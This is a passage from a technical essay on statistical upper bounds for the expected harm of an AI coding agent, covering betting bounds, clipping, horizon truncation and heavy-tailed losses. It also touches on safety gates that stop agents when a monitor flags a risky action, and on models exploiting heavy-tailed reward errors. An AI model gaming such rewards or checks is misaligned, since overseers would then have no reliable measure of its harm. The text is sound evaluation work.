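The Clopper–Pearson bound is valid if the company fixes the number of runs in advance. Suppose it plans 2,995 runs but, if some are harmful, keeps testing until the bound on p drops to 0.1%. An agent with a true harm probability just above 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing at 2,995 runs, a further 2.6% chance of passing at about 4,740 runs with one harmful run, and another 1.8% at about 6,300 with two. Together these give an error rate of 9.4%, and each further extension adds to it.

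Betting bounds avoid this problem because of a theorem that Jean Ville proved in 1939. In a fair game where the balance starts at 1 and cannot go below zero, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. This follows from the average balance of a large number of players who each stop on reaching 20. The average stays at 1 however long they play, because the game is fair, but it would be above 1 if more than one in 20 players had stopped with a balance of 20.

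The chance of wrongly rejecting the true expected harm at any point in the test is at most 5%, so the company can check the bound after every run, stop as soon as it is low enough, or continue after a bad result. Statisticians call a series of bounds with this property a confidence sequence. If no run causes harm, this flexibility requires no extra runs, since the all-in bet reaches a bound of $1,000 after 2,995 runs, the same number as the fixed-size test. If some runs do cause harm, the bound is looser than the fixed-size test's. With one $1 million loss in 3,000 runs, a Clopper–Pearson calculation with a fixed number of runs gives about $1,580, compared with $1,946 for the better of the two cautious bets in the table.

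Starting again with a fresh balance, or altering the agent halfway through, still begins a new test with its own 5% chance of error.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas require only that each run has the same expected harm given the results of all earlier runs, so the runs need not be fully independent. Thirty runs of the same scenario usually fail even this condition. The company could instead bet once on each scenario's average harm, but with 100 scenarios its limit would be about $29,500 per episode.

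### Why 3,000 is the minimum

The table below gives the comparison for the company's target. The Bernstein row relies on the variance being at most B times the expected harm.

| Method | Information used besides B | Limit after 3,000 harmless runs | Harmless runs needed for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Average harm | $22,300 | 1.5 million |
| Empirical Bernstein | Average and sample variance | $2,870 | 8,600 |
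| Bernstein | Average and a limit on the variance | $2,620 | 7,900 |
| Betting, half at risk | Harm in each run | $1,994 | 6,000 |
| Betting, all at risk | Harm in each run | $998 | 3,000 |

No method can improve on the last row, for the same reason that no method can certify a small harm probability with fewer runs. An agent that loses $1 million with probability just over 0.001 per episode, and otherwise does no harm, has an expected harm just over $1,000 and more than a 5% chance of a clean record in any test shorter than 2,995 runs. A method that works for every agent with harm between zero and B must also work for this one. Knowing the dollar amounts doesn't help, because every amount in a clean record is zero.

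Shekhar and Ramdas prove a more general limit. For any bounded distribution, they calculate a minimum width for confidence intervals from any valid method, based on how closely a distribution with a different mean can resemble the true one. The betting interval's width exceeds this minimum only by a factor of two and a term that grows with the logarithm of n. Better inequalities would therefore help little, and further improvement has to come from assumptions or a different way of sampling.

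Assuming a smaller maximum reduces the number of runs needed. If a spending limit or a backup guarantees that no episode can cause more than $100,000 of harm, about 300 harmless runs are enough to meet the $1,000 target. Even Hoeffding's inequality requires only about 15,000.

### Long episodes

Often the maximum harm for a whole episode is unknown, but the maximum for each step, b, is known. With T steps, the episode's harm cannot exceed T × b. Vincent and colleagues use this rule for robots, and recommend clipping the measured harm if it has no natural limit. For the coding agent, a maximum of $5,000 per tool call and a horizon of 200 calls would give the same B of $1 million.

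The number of runs Hoeffding requires is proportional to B², so it grows with T². Doubling the horizon to 400 calls raises it from 1.5 million harmless runs to 6 million. The number required by the all-in bet grows only in proportion to T, from about 3,000 to about 6,000.

If any single tool call could cost $1 million, the rule gives a maximum of $200 million over 200 calls. Meeting the $1,000 target would then require about 600,000 harmless runs with the all-in bet and 60 billion with Hoeffding. This maximum is usually far too high, because it can count the loss of the same database 200 times. A company that can show directly that everything within the agent's reach is worth at most $1 million should use that figure, however many calls a run contains. Otherwise, it can clip each run's harm at a chosen cap, as the next section describes.

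### Why steps are not separate samples

Three thousand episodes of 200 calls contain 600,000 tool calls. If each call were an independent observation, with a maximum harm of $5,000, the rule of three would limit expected harm to 2.5 cents per call, or $5 per episode.

Suppose, though, that the agent misreads its task in one episode in 1,000 and then does $5,000 of damage with every call. Each of these episodes costs $1 million, so the expected harm is $1,000 per episode. The agent still has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 episodes without a misreading, in which case all 600,000 calls are harmless. The limit of $5 would then be too low by a factor of 200. The relevant count is 3,000, the number of chances the agent had to misread a task.

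When observations are dependent, the proof of Hoeffding's inequality fails at the step that replaces the mean of a product with the product of the means. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* stresses that the inequality itself can also fail, since for some dependent observations the sample average never approaches the true mean, however many observations there are.

Some inequalities allow for dependence. They rely on martingales, which are quantities whose expected next value always equals their present value, like the balance in a fair game. Azuma's inequality, the martingale version of Hoeffding's, compares the observed harm with the sum of each step's expected harm, given everything that happened before that step. The comparison is valid, but the sum depends on the paths the agent happened to take. In the example, the first call of every episode has an expected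 harm of $5, because the agent might misread its task. Once it has read the task correctly, every later call has an expected harm of zero. Over 3,000 clean episodes, the sum is therefore $5 per episode, while the true expected harm is $1,000. The other $995 comes from later calls in episodes where the agent misreads its task, and none of the 3,000 runs included such a misreading.

Martingale methods can give a tighter limit on average harm if the company knows something about how the agent's mistakes spread. If no step, including the choice of task, could shift the episode's expected total harm across a range wider than $5,000, Azuma's inequality would give a limit of about $1,580 after 3,000 harmless episodes, compared with Hoeffding's $22,300. The number of runs needed would then grow with T instead of T². But the $5,000 assumption is false for the agent that misreads its task, since a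 single mistake raises its expected total harm from about $1,000 to $1 million. It's also doubtful for real coding agents, which can act for a long time on one early misunderstanding.

### Robot policies in simulation

Vincent and colleagues avoid the problem of dependent steps by treating each complete simulated run of a robot as one observation. The robot and its controller can be arbitrarily complicated, because the bounds depend only on a final score for how badly each run went. The bounds require independent runs and a simulator that matches the real world exactly. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption never quite holds.

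Their bound on the mean is the average cost after replacing the cheapest fraction √(ln(1/δ)/2n) of the runs with runs at the maximum cost. For 3,000 runs at 95% confidence, the fraction is 2.2%, so the method counts each of the 67 cheapest runs as costing the full $1 million. If every run was harmless, the bound is $22,300, the same as Hoeffding's. When costs vary, it is never higher than Hoeffding's and is often lower.

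Vincent and colleagues tested the bounds on three simulated robots from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They calculated each bound from 100 runs, allowing a 20% chance of error. They repeated this 1,000 times with fresh runs and compared the results with an estimate of the true value from 10,000 runs. Each bound held at least 80% of the time, as the theory requires. The bound on mean cost was somewhat loose, while the bound on the probability of failure was quite tight. The test was easy in one respect, because the robots' movements were deterministic and only their starting positions varied.

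Choosing the controller with the lowest bound raises the same problem as retesting an agent until it passes. Vincent and colleagues correct for this by replacing δ with 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m) when choosing among m controllers. If the company picked the best of 20 versions of its coding agent after 3,000 harmless runs of each, the all-in betting bound would rise from $998 to about $1,990.

### Execution thresholds for tool-using agents

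*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies Hoeffding's inequality to the decision whether to let an agent's proposed tool call run without further checks. The system estimates the probability that the call is wrong and, on a scale from 0 to 1, how serious the consequences would be, then multiplies the two to get a risk score. Calls that score below a threshold may run directly, and the system can send others to a verifier, a sandbox or a person.

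The operator wants the highest threshold at which the average harm of directly executed calls stays below a target ε. CASEL tries a fixed list of K thresholds and accepts one only if the average harm observed below it, plus √(ln(K/δ)/2n), is at most ε. Here n is the number of test records for calls that would run directly. Replacing 1/δ with K/δ is again the Bonferroni correction (or union bound), which lets the operator choose the best threshold after seeing the data.

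Because calls in the same episode are dependent, Zhang and colleagues kept one random call from each of 40,000 simulated episodes. They tried 20 thresholds with a 10% chance of error and repeated the experiment 20 times. Without a threshold, the policy ran 69.1% of calls directly, with a true average harm of 0.0048. The rule could certify this policy only for targets of at least 0.015, about three times the true average. At a target of 0.014, it limited the agent to running 62.3% of calls directly, and at lower targets it could not certify any threshold.

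The main obstacle was Hoeffding's allowance for sampling error, which was about 0.010. With 160,000 episodes, the rule could certify a threshold for a target of 0.009 in all 20 repetitions and for a target of 0.008 in eight. The true average harm did not exceed the target in any of the experiments. An empirical Bernstein bound would probably have done much better, because harm was rare. With the original 40,000 episodes, that bound's allowance for the policy without a threshold would have been at most about 0.002, which would have permitted a target of about 0.007.

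The target is also set per directly executed call, so the harm it allows over a whole episode is higher. The simulated episodes had 20 calls each. With a target of 0.014 and 62.3% of calls running directly, the guarantee allows average harm of up to about 0.17 per episode, where 1 is the worst possible harm from one call. It doesn't cover harm from the calls that the system sent for checking.

Zhang and colleagues tried to control harm over whole episodes with a running budget. The system subtracted each directly executed call's estimated risk from the budget and stopped allowing direct execution when the budget ran out. Expected harms add up even when steps are dependent, so this would limit the average harm from direct execution if every estimate were at least as large as the call's true expected harm. In the simulation, the estimate was too low for 54% of directly executed calls. With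 a budget of 0.04 per episode, actual harm from direct execution was 10% over the limit.

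## Clipping large harms and stopping runs early

The $1 million cap and the 200-call horizon make the coding agent's harm easier to bound, but each leaves some harm out. To bound all the harm its agent does, the company has to bound the omitted harm separately and add that to the bound on the rest.

### What the cap leaves out

Any loss H consists of the part up to the cap, min(H, B), and the excess above it. One way to average the excess is to picture it as a stack of single dollars, starting at B. An episode includes the dollar at height x only if its loss exceeds x, so on average that dollar contributes P(H > x). Adding up every dollar above B gives the clipping remainder:

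**E[H] = E[min(H, B)] + ∫ (from B to ∞) P(H > x) dx**

E stands for the expected value. Suppose an agent loses $3 million in one episode in 10,000 and nothing in the others. If harm is clipped at $1 million, the expected clipped harm is 0.0001 × $1 million, or $100. P(H > x) is 0.0001 for x between $1 million and $3 million and zero above $3 million, so the remainder is 0.0001 × $2 million, or $200. Together they equal the true expected harm of $300.

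Clipping can only lower expected harm, so an upper bound on expected clipped harm can be lower than the true expected harm. For example, an agent that loses $50 million in one of every 10,000 episodes on average has a 74% chance of causing no harm in 3,000 episodes. If it causes none, the all-in betting bound is $998 per episode. This is above the agent's expected clipped harm of $100 but well below its true expected harm of $5,000.

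A lower cap reduces the reported bound without making the agent safer. After 3,000 harmless runs, the all-in bound is about 0.1% of the cap. With a cap of $10,000, the company could report a bound of $10 per episode, but any harm above $10,000 in an episode would go into the remainder. A bound on clipped harm is hard to interpret without the cap, so the two should appear together. The company should also choose the cap before the test so that it can't lower the cap after an expensive run to make that run count for less.

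### Clipping steps, clipping episodes and discarding

Some evaluators cap the loss at each step instead of the episode's total loss, and some discard large values. These rules can give very different results for the same trajectory. Suppose an episode's four tool calls lose $0, $700,000, $400,000 and $100,000, for a true total of $1.2 million. Under each rule in the table, a four-call episode counts for at most $1 million.

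| Rule | Harm recorded |
|---|---|
| Clip the episode's total at $1 million | $1,000,000 |
| Clip each call at $250,000 | $600,000 |
| Discard any call above $250,000 | $100,000 |
| Discard any episode above $1 million | 0 |

If the step caps add up to B, clipping each step never records more harm than clipping the total at B. The difference is greatest when one call does all the damage. With 200 calls and a cap of $5,000 per call, deleting a $1 million database counts as a $5,000 loss. A cap of $1 million per call would record the full loss, but it would also raise the maximum for the episode back to the previous section's $200 million.

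Clipping the total is also enough for the bounds to hold. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, earlier work had usually assumed that every reward lies in a known range. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth, 2025) assumes only that the sum of rewards over an episode lies in a known range, and applies Hoeffding's inequality to that sum. Individual rewards can be very large or negative, as long as the total stays in range.

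When a coding agent repairs its own mistakes, the repairs count as negative harm, and clipping each step can overstate the total harm as well as understate it. For example, if two calls each do $200,000 of damage and a third undoes all of it, the total is zero. Clipping each call at $250,000 in either direction would count only $250,000 of the $400,000 repair and record $150,000 of harm.

With a cap of $1 million on the episode, discarding counts a loss of exactly $1 million in full but counts a loss one dollar larger as zero. It leaves out the clipping remainder plus B × P(H > B), which is the whole $300 for the agent that loses $3 million once in 10,000 episodes. Discarding can be a reasonable way to estimate an average if the estimate allows for the missing part, but it is a poor way to keep a safety record because it makes the worst runs look the same as harmless ones. Papers on heavy-tailed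 data often use "truncation" to mean discarding, so it is worth checking which rule a result assumes.

### Limiting the remainder

Runs alone can't limit the remainder, since harm above the cap has no known maximum. The usual extra assumption is a moment bound, a limit on the average of H raised to some power above 1:

**E[H^(1+ε)] ≤ M, with 0 < ε ≤ 1**

When ε is 1, this requires H to have a finite variance. A smaller ε allows heavier tails. Whenever H exceeds B, H^ε exceeds B^ε, so H = H^(1+ε)/H^ε is less than H^(1+ε)/B^ε. The excess H − B is smaller still. Taking averages gives

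**clipping remainder ≤ M/B^ε**

If ε = 0.5 and M = 500,000, a $1 million loss can occur as often as once in 2,000 episodes, or a $100 million loss once in 2 million. With a cap of $1 million, the remainder is at most 500,000/1,000, or $500, the figure in the opening section's table of five terms. Raising the cap to $4 million would halve this bound.

The limit M/B^ε cannot be lowered when losses above the cap are discarded, since all the large losses might be just above it. Clipping leaves out less because it keeps the first B dollars of each loss. With ε = 0.5, the amount left out is at most 0.385 times M/B^ε, and the worst case is an agent whose large losses are all three times the cap. In the example, this lowers the limit from $500 to $192. The rest of the calculation uses the simpler M/B^ε.

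### Choosing the cap

A higher cap leaves out less harm but increases the sampling error. Bernstein's inequality makes the trade-off explicit, given a limit on the variance of clipped harm. The square of min(H, B) is at most B^(1−ε) × H^(1+ε), so the variance is at most M × B^(1−ε). Putting this into Bernstein's inequality and adding the remainder gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

**expected harm ≤ average clipped harm + √(2M × B^(1−ε) × ln(1/δ)/n) + B × ln(1/δ)/3n + M/B^ε**

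The table gives results for 3,000 harmless runs at 95% confidence, with the same ε and M. Sampling error here is the sum of the two terms that contain n.

| Cap | Sampling error | Limit on remainder | Limit on expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $319 | $5,000 | $5,319 |
| $100,000 | $595 | $1,581 | $2,176 |
| $630,000 | $1,100 | $630 | $1,730 |
| $1 million | $1,332 | $500 | $1,832 |
| $10 million | $5,106 | $158 | $5,264 |

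A good cap makes the error terms similar in size. The standard choice is

**B = (Mn/ln(1/δ))^(1/(1+ε))**

With this cap, every error term is a multiple of the same quantity:

**R = M^(1/(1+ε)) × (ln(1/δ)/n)^(ε/(1+ε))**

The remainder is at most R, the square-root term is √2 × R, and the last sampling term is R/3, for a total of about 2.75R. In the example, the cap is about $630,000 and R is about $630, which gives the $1,730 in the table. Any cap from $500,000 to $1 million gives nearly the same limit, so the cap need not be exact. Replacing Bernstein's inequality with the all-in bet would lower the limit to about $1,260 at the same cap.

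Much of this limit comes from the assumption that E[H^1.5] ≤ 500,000, which by itself implies that expected harm is at most M^(1/(1+ε)), or about $6,300 per episode. With Bernstein's inequality, the 3,000 harmless runs reduce that figure by a factor of 3.6.

Halving R takes 2^((1+ε)/ε) times as many runs, because R shrinks in proportion to n^(−ε/(1+ε)). That means four times as many runs when ε is 1, eight times when ε is 0.5 and 32 times when ε is 0.25. To get from $1,730 to $865 in the example, the company would need 24,000 harmless runs and would have to raise the cap to about $2.5 million. If it kept the cap at $630,000, it would still have to allow $630 for the remainder, however many runs it added.

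### The truncated mean and its later uses

The calculation comes, with small changes, from *Bandits with heavy tail* by Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012). In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options whose average payoffs it doesn't know. Most earlier work had assumed that extreme payoffs are very rare, but Bubeck and colleagues assumed only a moment bound. One of their estimators was a truncated mean, which replaces large values with zero before averaging. Its threshold for the t-th observation is (Mt/ln(1/δ))^(1/(1+ε)), which rises with t, so more is cut from early observations. Their error limit is therefore 4R instead of 2.75R, but it shrinks at the same rate. A company that fixes its number of runs in advance can use one cap throughout.

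The main advantage of truncation is that its error limit grows only slowly as the required confidence rises. Zhuang and Sui (2021) point out in *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that the error limit for a plain average grows with a power of 1/δ, while the truncated mean's grows only with a power of log(1/δ). With ε = 0.5, going from 95% to 99.9% confidence multiplies the plain average's limit by about 14 and the truncated mean's by about 1.3.

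This advantage matters less for a safety evaluation than for learning, because the plain average goes badly wrong mostly when one enormous value pulls it too high. Harm is never negative, so the plain average is never below the clipped average. The company could therefore put the plain average into the bound above and the limit would still hold, though it might be much higher than necessary.

Researchers soon used the idea in other settings. *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (2026) credits Bubeck and his co-authors with pioneering truncated means for heavy-tailed bandits. It also describes later work that combined truncation with Bayesian optimisation, a way to search for a system's best settings. *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2025) calls the guarantee well known and uses it with the same constant of 4.

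Zhuang and Sui applied this idea to reinforcement learning with an algorithm called Heavy-Q-Learning. It sets a step's reward to zero if the reward exceeds a threshold, which rises as the agent gains experience of the same action in the same situation. It also adds an allowance for the error from heavy tails. Both the threshold and the allowance depend on a moment bound that the designer must supply. In a version for neural networks, they replaced the bound with a constant tuned separately for each environment. Tuning may be good enough for training, where a bad value shows up as poor performance, but it provides no guarantee about unseen losses.

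Some later estimators have smaller errors than the truncated mean. For example, *Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (Agrawal, Juneja and Koolen, 2021) describes one that concentrates faster but can take a lot of computation. The next section covers whether any estimator can improve on the rate itself.

### Why the same runs cannot supply M

If the company estimated M from its 3,000 harmless runs, both the estimate and the remainder would be zero. But an agent that does $1 billion of damage once in 100,000 episodes, on average, has a 97% chance of causing no harm in 3,000 runs. Its expected harm is $10,000 per episode, nearly six times the $1,730 limit. The limit fails for this agent because its true moment is more than 600 times the assumed M.

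Test runs can sometimes show that M is too small. If M = 500,000 and ε = 0.5, a $50 million loss can happen at most about once in 700,000 episodes. If one occurred in 3,000 runs, the company should distrust M and abandon the limit. Clipping would otherwise hide the problem, because with a cap of $630,000 the loss would add only about $210 to the average. Seeing no such loss is weak evidence that M is large enough.

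Genalti and Metelli (2026) make the same point about learning in *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, arguing that ε and M are among the hardest quantities to infer from limited data because both describe rare events. An earlier paper, *(ε, u)-Adaptive Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2023), proved that no algorithm can match the best worst-case guarantees available when ε and M are known unless it is given both. Genalti and Metelli show that even when ε is 1, an algorithm that isn't given M but must have equally good guarantees on easy and hard problems has a total shortfall against the best option that grows as the number of rounds to the power 2/3. An algorithm that is given M can keep the power at 1/2, apart from logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is a tenfold difference. They also prove that no strategy can guarantee good performance for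 all values of ε at once.

A guarantee for these learners can contain the unknown M as a multiplier and still be useful, because the learner only has to choose well. An evaluator has to report a limit in dollars, which can't be calculated from such a guarantee without knowing M. *Quantile of Means* (2026) avoids truncation and allows non-negative losses with a finite but unknown variance. However, its loss estimates are deliberately optimistic, which helps a learner explore but makes them unsuitable for a safety limit, which should not underestimate harm.

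M therefore has to come from other sources, such as the value of the systems the agent can reach, contractual limits on liability or records of past incidents. None of these is precise. R is proportional to M^(1/(1+ε)), so if the true M were ten times the assumed value, the limit in the example should have been about $8,000. A later section covers another option, fitting a curve to observed losses and extending it above the cap, which has its own assumptions.

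### When a cap is appropriate

A cap is easiest to defend when it matches a real maximum loss. If an insurance policy pays at most $1 million per incident, harm clipped at $1 million equals the insurer's loss, and the insurer needs no moment bound. The customer pays the rest. If everything within the agent's reach is worth at most $1 million in total, no harm exceeds the cap. If it is worth $100 million, the company should set the cap there, and 3,000 harmless runs then give a limit of about $99,800 per episode. This is much higher than the $998 limit with a $1 million cap, but it covers all the harm the agent could do in the simulator.

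Even an arbitrary cap has statistical benefits. Harm clipped at a cap of B has a variance of at most B²/4, so the bounds for harm with a known maximum apply however heavy the tail is. A cap also limits the effect of grading errors. If a grader wrongly valued one harmless run at $10 billion, the plain average over 3,000 runs would rise by more than $3 million, while the average with each run capped at $1 million would rise by $333.

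Clipping may understate the harms that matter most. Suppose that in a million episodes, Agent C causes ten losses of $1 million each, and Agent D causes five losses of $50 million each. Agent C's expected harm is $10 per episode and Agent D's is $250. Capping each loss at $1 million leaves Agent C's figure at $10 but lowers Agent D's to $5. A developer who compared the agents on clipped harm would therefore choose Agent D, even though its expected harm is 25 times Agent C's.

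The same problem arises when developers train on a clipped quantity. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the example of a stock-trading agent whose developers clip its profits and losses. Clipping changes the agent's training goal, because the agent has no incentive to account for very large gains or losses, although these can decide whether the trading succeeds.

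But Kwa and colleagues also show why a developer might want a bounded reward. Developers often train a language model to score well on a learned reward while penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour. If the errors in that reward are heavy-tailed, some models can score arbitrarily high while behaving almost identically to the original and being no more useful. On very rare occasions, these models produce an output that the reward enormously overvalues. A bounded reward prevents this. The open-source reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails, so the problem may not affect current models.

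Whether to clip depends on whether the extreme values are more likely to be errors or real losses. For the coding agent, they could be either. The company can clip to calculate its limit and still list every run above the cap with its unclipped value, so that a person can check whether the loss was real.

### Stopping at the horizon

Stopping a simulated run at 200 calls also leaves out any harm from later steps. As long as those steps only add harm, stopping early can only underestimate the run's harm, as clipping does.

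Most theory on this comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers usually discount later rewards. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward at step t by γ^t. If harm per step is at most b, the largest possible discounted harm from any point onward is b/(1 − γ). Stopping after T steps therefore leaves out at most

**γ^T × b/(1 − γ)**

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses this limit with b = 1 and notes that the omitted part is never negative. *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (2026) derives it for a different problem and shows that it can't be improved without an assumption about what happens after the cut-off. The coding agent would reach the limit if it did no harm for 200 calls and then caused the maximum loss on every later call.

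With b = $5,000 and γ = 0.99, stopping after 200 calls could leave out as much as $67,000 of discounted harm. Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, found that an artificial step limit biased their estimates of long-run reward for simulated robots in the same way. They extended the limit until the reward left out was below a chosen tolerance τ, which takes ln(τ(1 − γ)/b)/ln(γ) steps. For a tolerance of $100, the coding agent would need 848 calls, or 10,815 if γ were 0.999. Kernbach and colleagues add these steps after the original limit because they need accurate estimates at every step up to it. The company only needs an estimate from the start of the episode, so it can count from the first call.

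However, discounting is hard to justify for harm. Deleting a database does as much harm at call 300 as at call 3, but with γ = 0.99 the later deletion would count for 5% of its harm. A limit on discounted harm therefore doesn't limit the actual harm, for much the same reason that a limit on clipped harm doesn't. Discounting is accurate if every run has the same chance, 1 − γ, of ending after each call, since γ^t is then the chance that the run reaches step t, but real tasks rarely end that way.

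Without discounting, the limit is the fourth of the five terms in the opening section, which counts every run that outlasts T at the full cap:

**neglected clipped harm ≤ B × P(the run lasts more than T steps)**

Suppose six of the company's 3,000 simulated runs are still going at 200 calls, and none of the 3,000 has caused any harm by then. The simplest safe treatment is to record each of the six as a $1 million loss. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound for six bad runs in 3,000 is 0.39%, which gives a limit of about $3,900 per episode. That limit covers the clipped harm before call 200 and anything that might happen after it. If the company had recorded the six as harmless, it would have reported a limit of $998.

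Letting those six runs continue to 2,000 calls would add at most 10,800 calls, which is under 4% of the test if the average run takes 100 calls. If all six finished without harm, the limit would drop to $998, with no gap from runs cut off at the horizon. Deployed runs may still be longer than simulated ones because customers may set bigger tasks. The company should therefore compare its horizon with the lengths of real sessions.

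It could also enforce the 200-call limit in deployment. No deployed run could then go on longer than the simulated runs, so the fourth of the five terms would be zero. The cut-off might itself cause damage, for example by interrupting the agent halfway through moving a database. But the simulated runs stop at the same point, so a grader can include that damage.

Zhao and colleagues examine the related case of a safety gate that stops an agent when a monitor gives one of its actions a high risk score. No earlier log shows what happens after such a stop, so they require the organisation running the agent to declare what it will assume. They count a stopped episode as a failed task, include any harm already done and assume no later harm. To apply this rule to old logs, the organisation has to know when each harm happened, because the gate would not have prevented harm that came before it acted.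 When the logs recorded only whether an episode was harmful, the harm ceiling they could certify for a stopping gate rose by up to 2.5 times. If the coding agent's developer logged the call at which each loss occurs, it could calculate the limit for any shorter horizon from the same 3,000 runs.

### Mixing short and long runs

A run that reaches the horizon without harm is like a patient who is still alive when a medical trial ends. Statisticians call such an observation censored, because they know only that the event had not happened by the time observation stopped. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) applies survival analysis to the number of outputs a language model produces for a prompt before an unsafe one. Counting stops when the sampling budget for a prompt runs out, but unlike doctors running a trial, the researchers can choose how to divide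 the total budget among prompts.

A developer can also choose the length of each simulated run. Poiani, Metelli and Restelli (2023), in *Truncating Trajectories in Monte Carlo Reinforcement Learning*, study how to divide a fixed number of steps between short and long runs. Their estimator averages the reward at each step over the runs that reached it, then adds up the discounted averages. It is unbiased if at least one run goes the full length. They give a simple schedule that samples early steps more often, because those steps have more effect on a discounted total. The schedule's Hoeffding-type interval is at most about 41% wider than the best possible.

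Unbiasedness is a weak guarantee for rare harm. If only one run goes the full length, that run has to represent everything that happens late in an episode. The estimate would be correct on average over many tests, but nearly every test would give zero for late harm and a rare one would give a huge figure.

Suppose the company has a budget of 600,000 calls. It could run 3,000 episodes of 200 calls, or 1,000 episodes of 200 calls and 8,000 that stop at 50. The mixed test includes 9,000 runs of the first 50 calls. But if every run is harmless, its upper bound on the chance of harm in a full episode is at least 0.3%, compared with 0.1% for full runs alone, because only 1,000 runs continue past call 50. Short runs also don't show whether an episode's total would have exceeded the cap.

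A fixed schedule requires guessing in advance when the harm will happen. A follow-up study, *Truncating Trajectories in Monte Carlo Policy Evaluation* (Poiani, Metelli and colleagues, 2024), presents RIDO, an algorithm designed to learn this during the test. RIDO runs a batch of episodes, estimates how much the reward varies at each step and uses those estimates to choose the lengths of the next batch. It was the most competitive method across the paper's test environments. But with harm as rare as the coding agent's, the estimated variance would be zero at every step, and RIDO would have to rely only on its built-in safety margin. The paper also describes a case where the whole reward arrives at the last step, so any shortening makes the estimate worse.

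### Harm that comes after the run

Some harm occurs even later, after the run has ended. Suppose the coding agent introduces a flaw in a login page at call 50 and finishes its task at call 80. Three months later, an attacker uses the flaw to steal customer records. If the company counts only losses during the run, it records a loss of zero. A longer horizon or more runs would not capture the theft, because it happens after the run ends. The allowance for horizon truncation doesn't cover the theft either, since it applies only to runs that last more than 200 calls.

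One remedy is to grade what the agent leaves behind, such as the code it writes. Suppose that 1% of runs introduce a flaw and that one flaw in 100 leads to a $1 million theft, so the expected harm is $100 per run. A test that counts only thefts will record nothing, but a scan of the finished code should find about 30 flaws in 3,000 runs. If it finds exactly 30, the upper bound on the chance of a flaw is about 1.36%. Multiplying that by one in 100 and by $1 million gives an upper bound of about $136 on the expected harm per run. AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra similarly counted supply-chain attacks instead of the damage to users of the affected software.

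Flaws are common enough to measure, but the test doesn't measure how often a flaw leads to a loss, so the company has to get that figure elsewhere. If one flaw in ten led to a theft, the limit would be $1,360. As with any grader, the company also has to divide the limit by the scan's sensitivity.

The company could instead keep the simulation going after the agent stops, with simulated users and attackers working on the finished software. It would then observe thefts directly, but in this example they happen in only about one in 10,000 episodes, so 3,000 runs would still have a 74% chance of showing none. The simulated attackers would also have to be as persistent as real ones, or the simulation would understate the harm the flaws cause.

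## Heavy-tailed harm and what cannot be guaranteed

Every limit on average harm so far has needed a figure from outside the test, either a maximum loss B or a moment bound M. Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved in 1956 that no method can limit average harm without such a figure.

### Two agents that no test can separate

Suppose Agent E never causes harm. Agent F is the same, except that it causes a loss of L dollars in one episode in a million, on average. Agent F has a 99.7% chance of causing no loss in 3,000 runs, and nobody could then tell its record from Agent E's.

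Suppose a method gives an upper limit of $1,000 on expected harm per episode after 3,000 harmless runs. It will give the same limit for Agent F in 99.7% of tests. But if L is $10 billion, Agent F's expected harm is $10,000 per episode, so the limit is too low in nearly every test, although the method was supposed to be wrong in at most 5% of them. A higher finite limit doesn't help, because L can always be larger. More runs don't help either. With 3 million runs, the same problem arises for an agent that loses $10 trillion once in a billion episodes.

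The argument also covers agents that cause some harm during testing. If a method always reports a finite limit, then for any agent there is some figure U that the limit stays below in at least 99% of tests. The agent could have an additional way to fail, rare enough that 99% of tests miss it and harmful enough to raise expected harm above U. The limit would then be too low in at least 98% of tests. A method that is valid at 95% confidence for every possible distribution of harm must therefore report an infinite limit at least 95% of the time, for any agent. A company could meet that standard without testing, by reporting zero with 5% probability and infinity otherwise.

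*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the theorem for outcomes with no limit in either direction. Harm can't go below zero, but the result still holds for upper bounds because the argument only adds large losses. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) sets out further consequences. Bahadur and Savage let the tester decide after each run whether to continue, so a flexible stopping rule doesn't avoid the problem. They also showed that the data can't bound the variance or the largest possible loss. The company therefore can't solve the problem by first estimating B from its own runs.

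### What the argument assumes

The most important assumption is that harm has no known ceiling. Agents E and F both have a largest possible loss, and every power of their harm has a finite average. So the company needs a number for the maximum or the variance, not just the assumption that one exists. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) similarly concludes that estimating the mean is provably impossible without a known moment bound.

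The argument fails if the harm has a known ceiling, because L can't exceed it. Expected harm can then be large only if the failure is common enough to show up in testing. This is why 3,000 harmless runs and a $1 million ceiling gave a limit of $998. But a correct ceiling can still be too high to be useful. Few people would dispute that one episode can cost at most $100 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy. With that ceiling, the same 3,000 runs give a limit of about $100 billion per episode.

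The argument also assumes that the company has only the results of the runs. An engineer who reads the agent's permissions may be able to show that it can't reach anything worth $10 billion, which would rule out Agent F without any statistics.

Finally, the guarantee has to hold for every distribution of harm, however implausible. A Bayesian could reasonably object that some distributions deserve little weight, but the estimate of expected harm can then depend almost entirely on how likely the developer thought those distributions were before the test. Suppose a developer gives a probability of one in 1,000 to the agent being like F, with L at $10 billion, and otherwise believes it is like E. The developer's expected harm is $10 per episode before the test and $9.97 after 3,000 harmless runs, because the runs barely change the developer's opinion about F.

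### Why lower bounds survive

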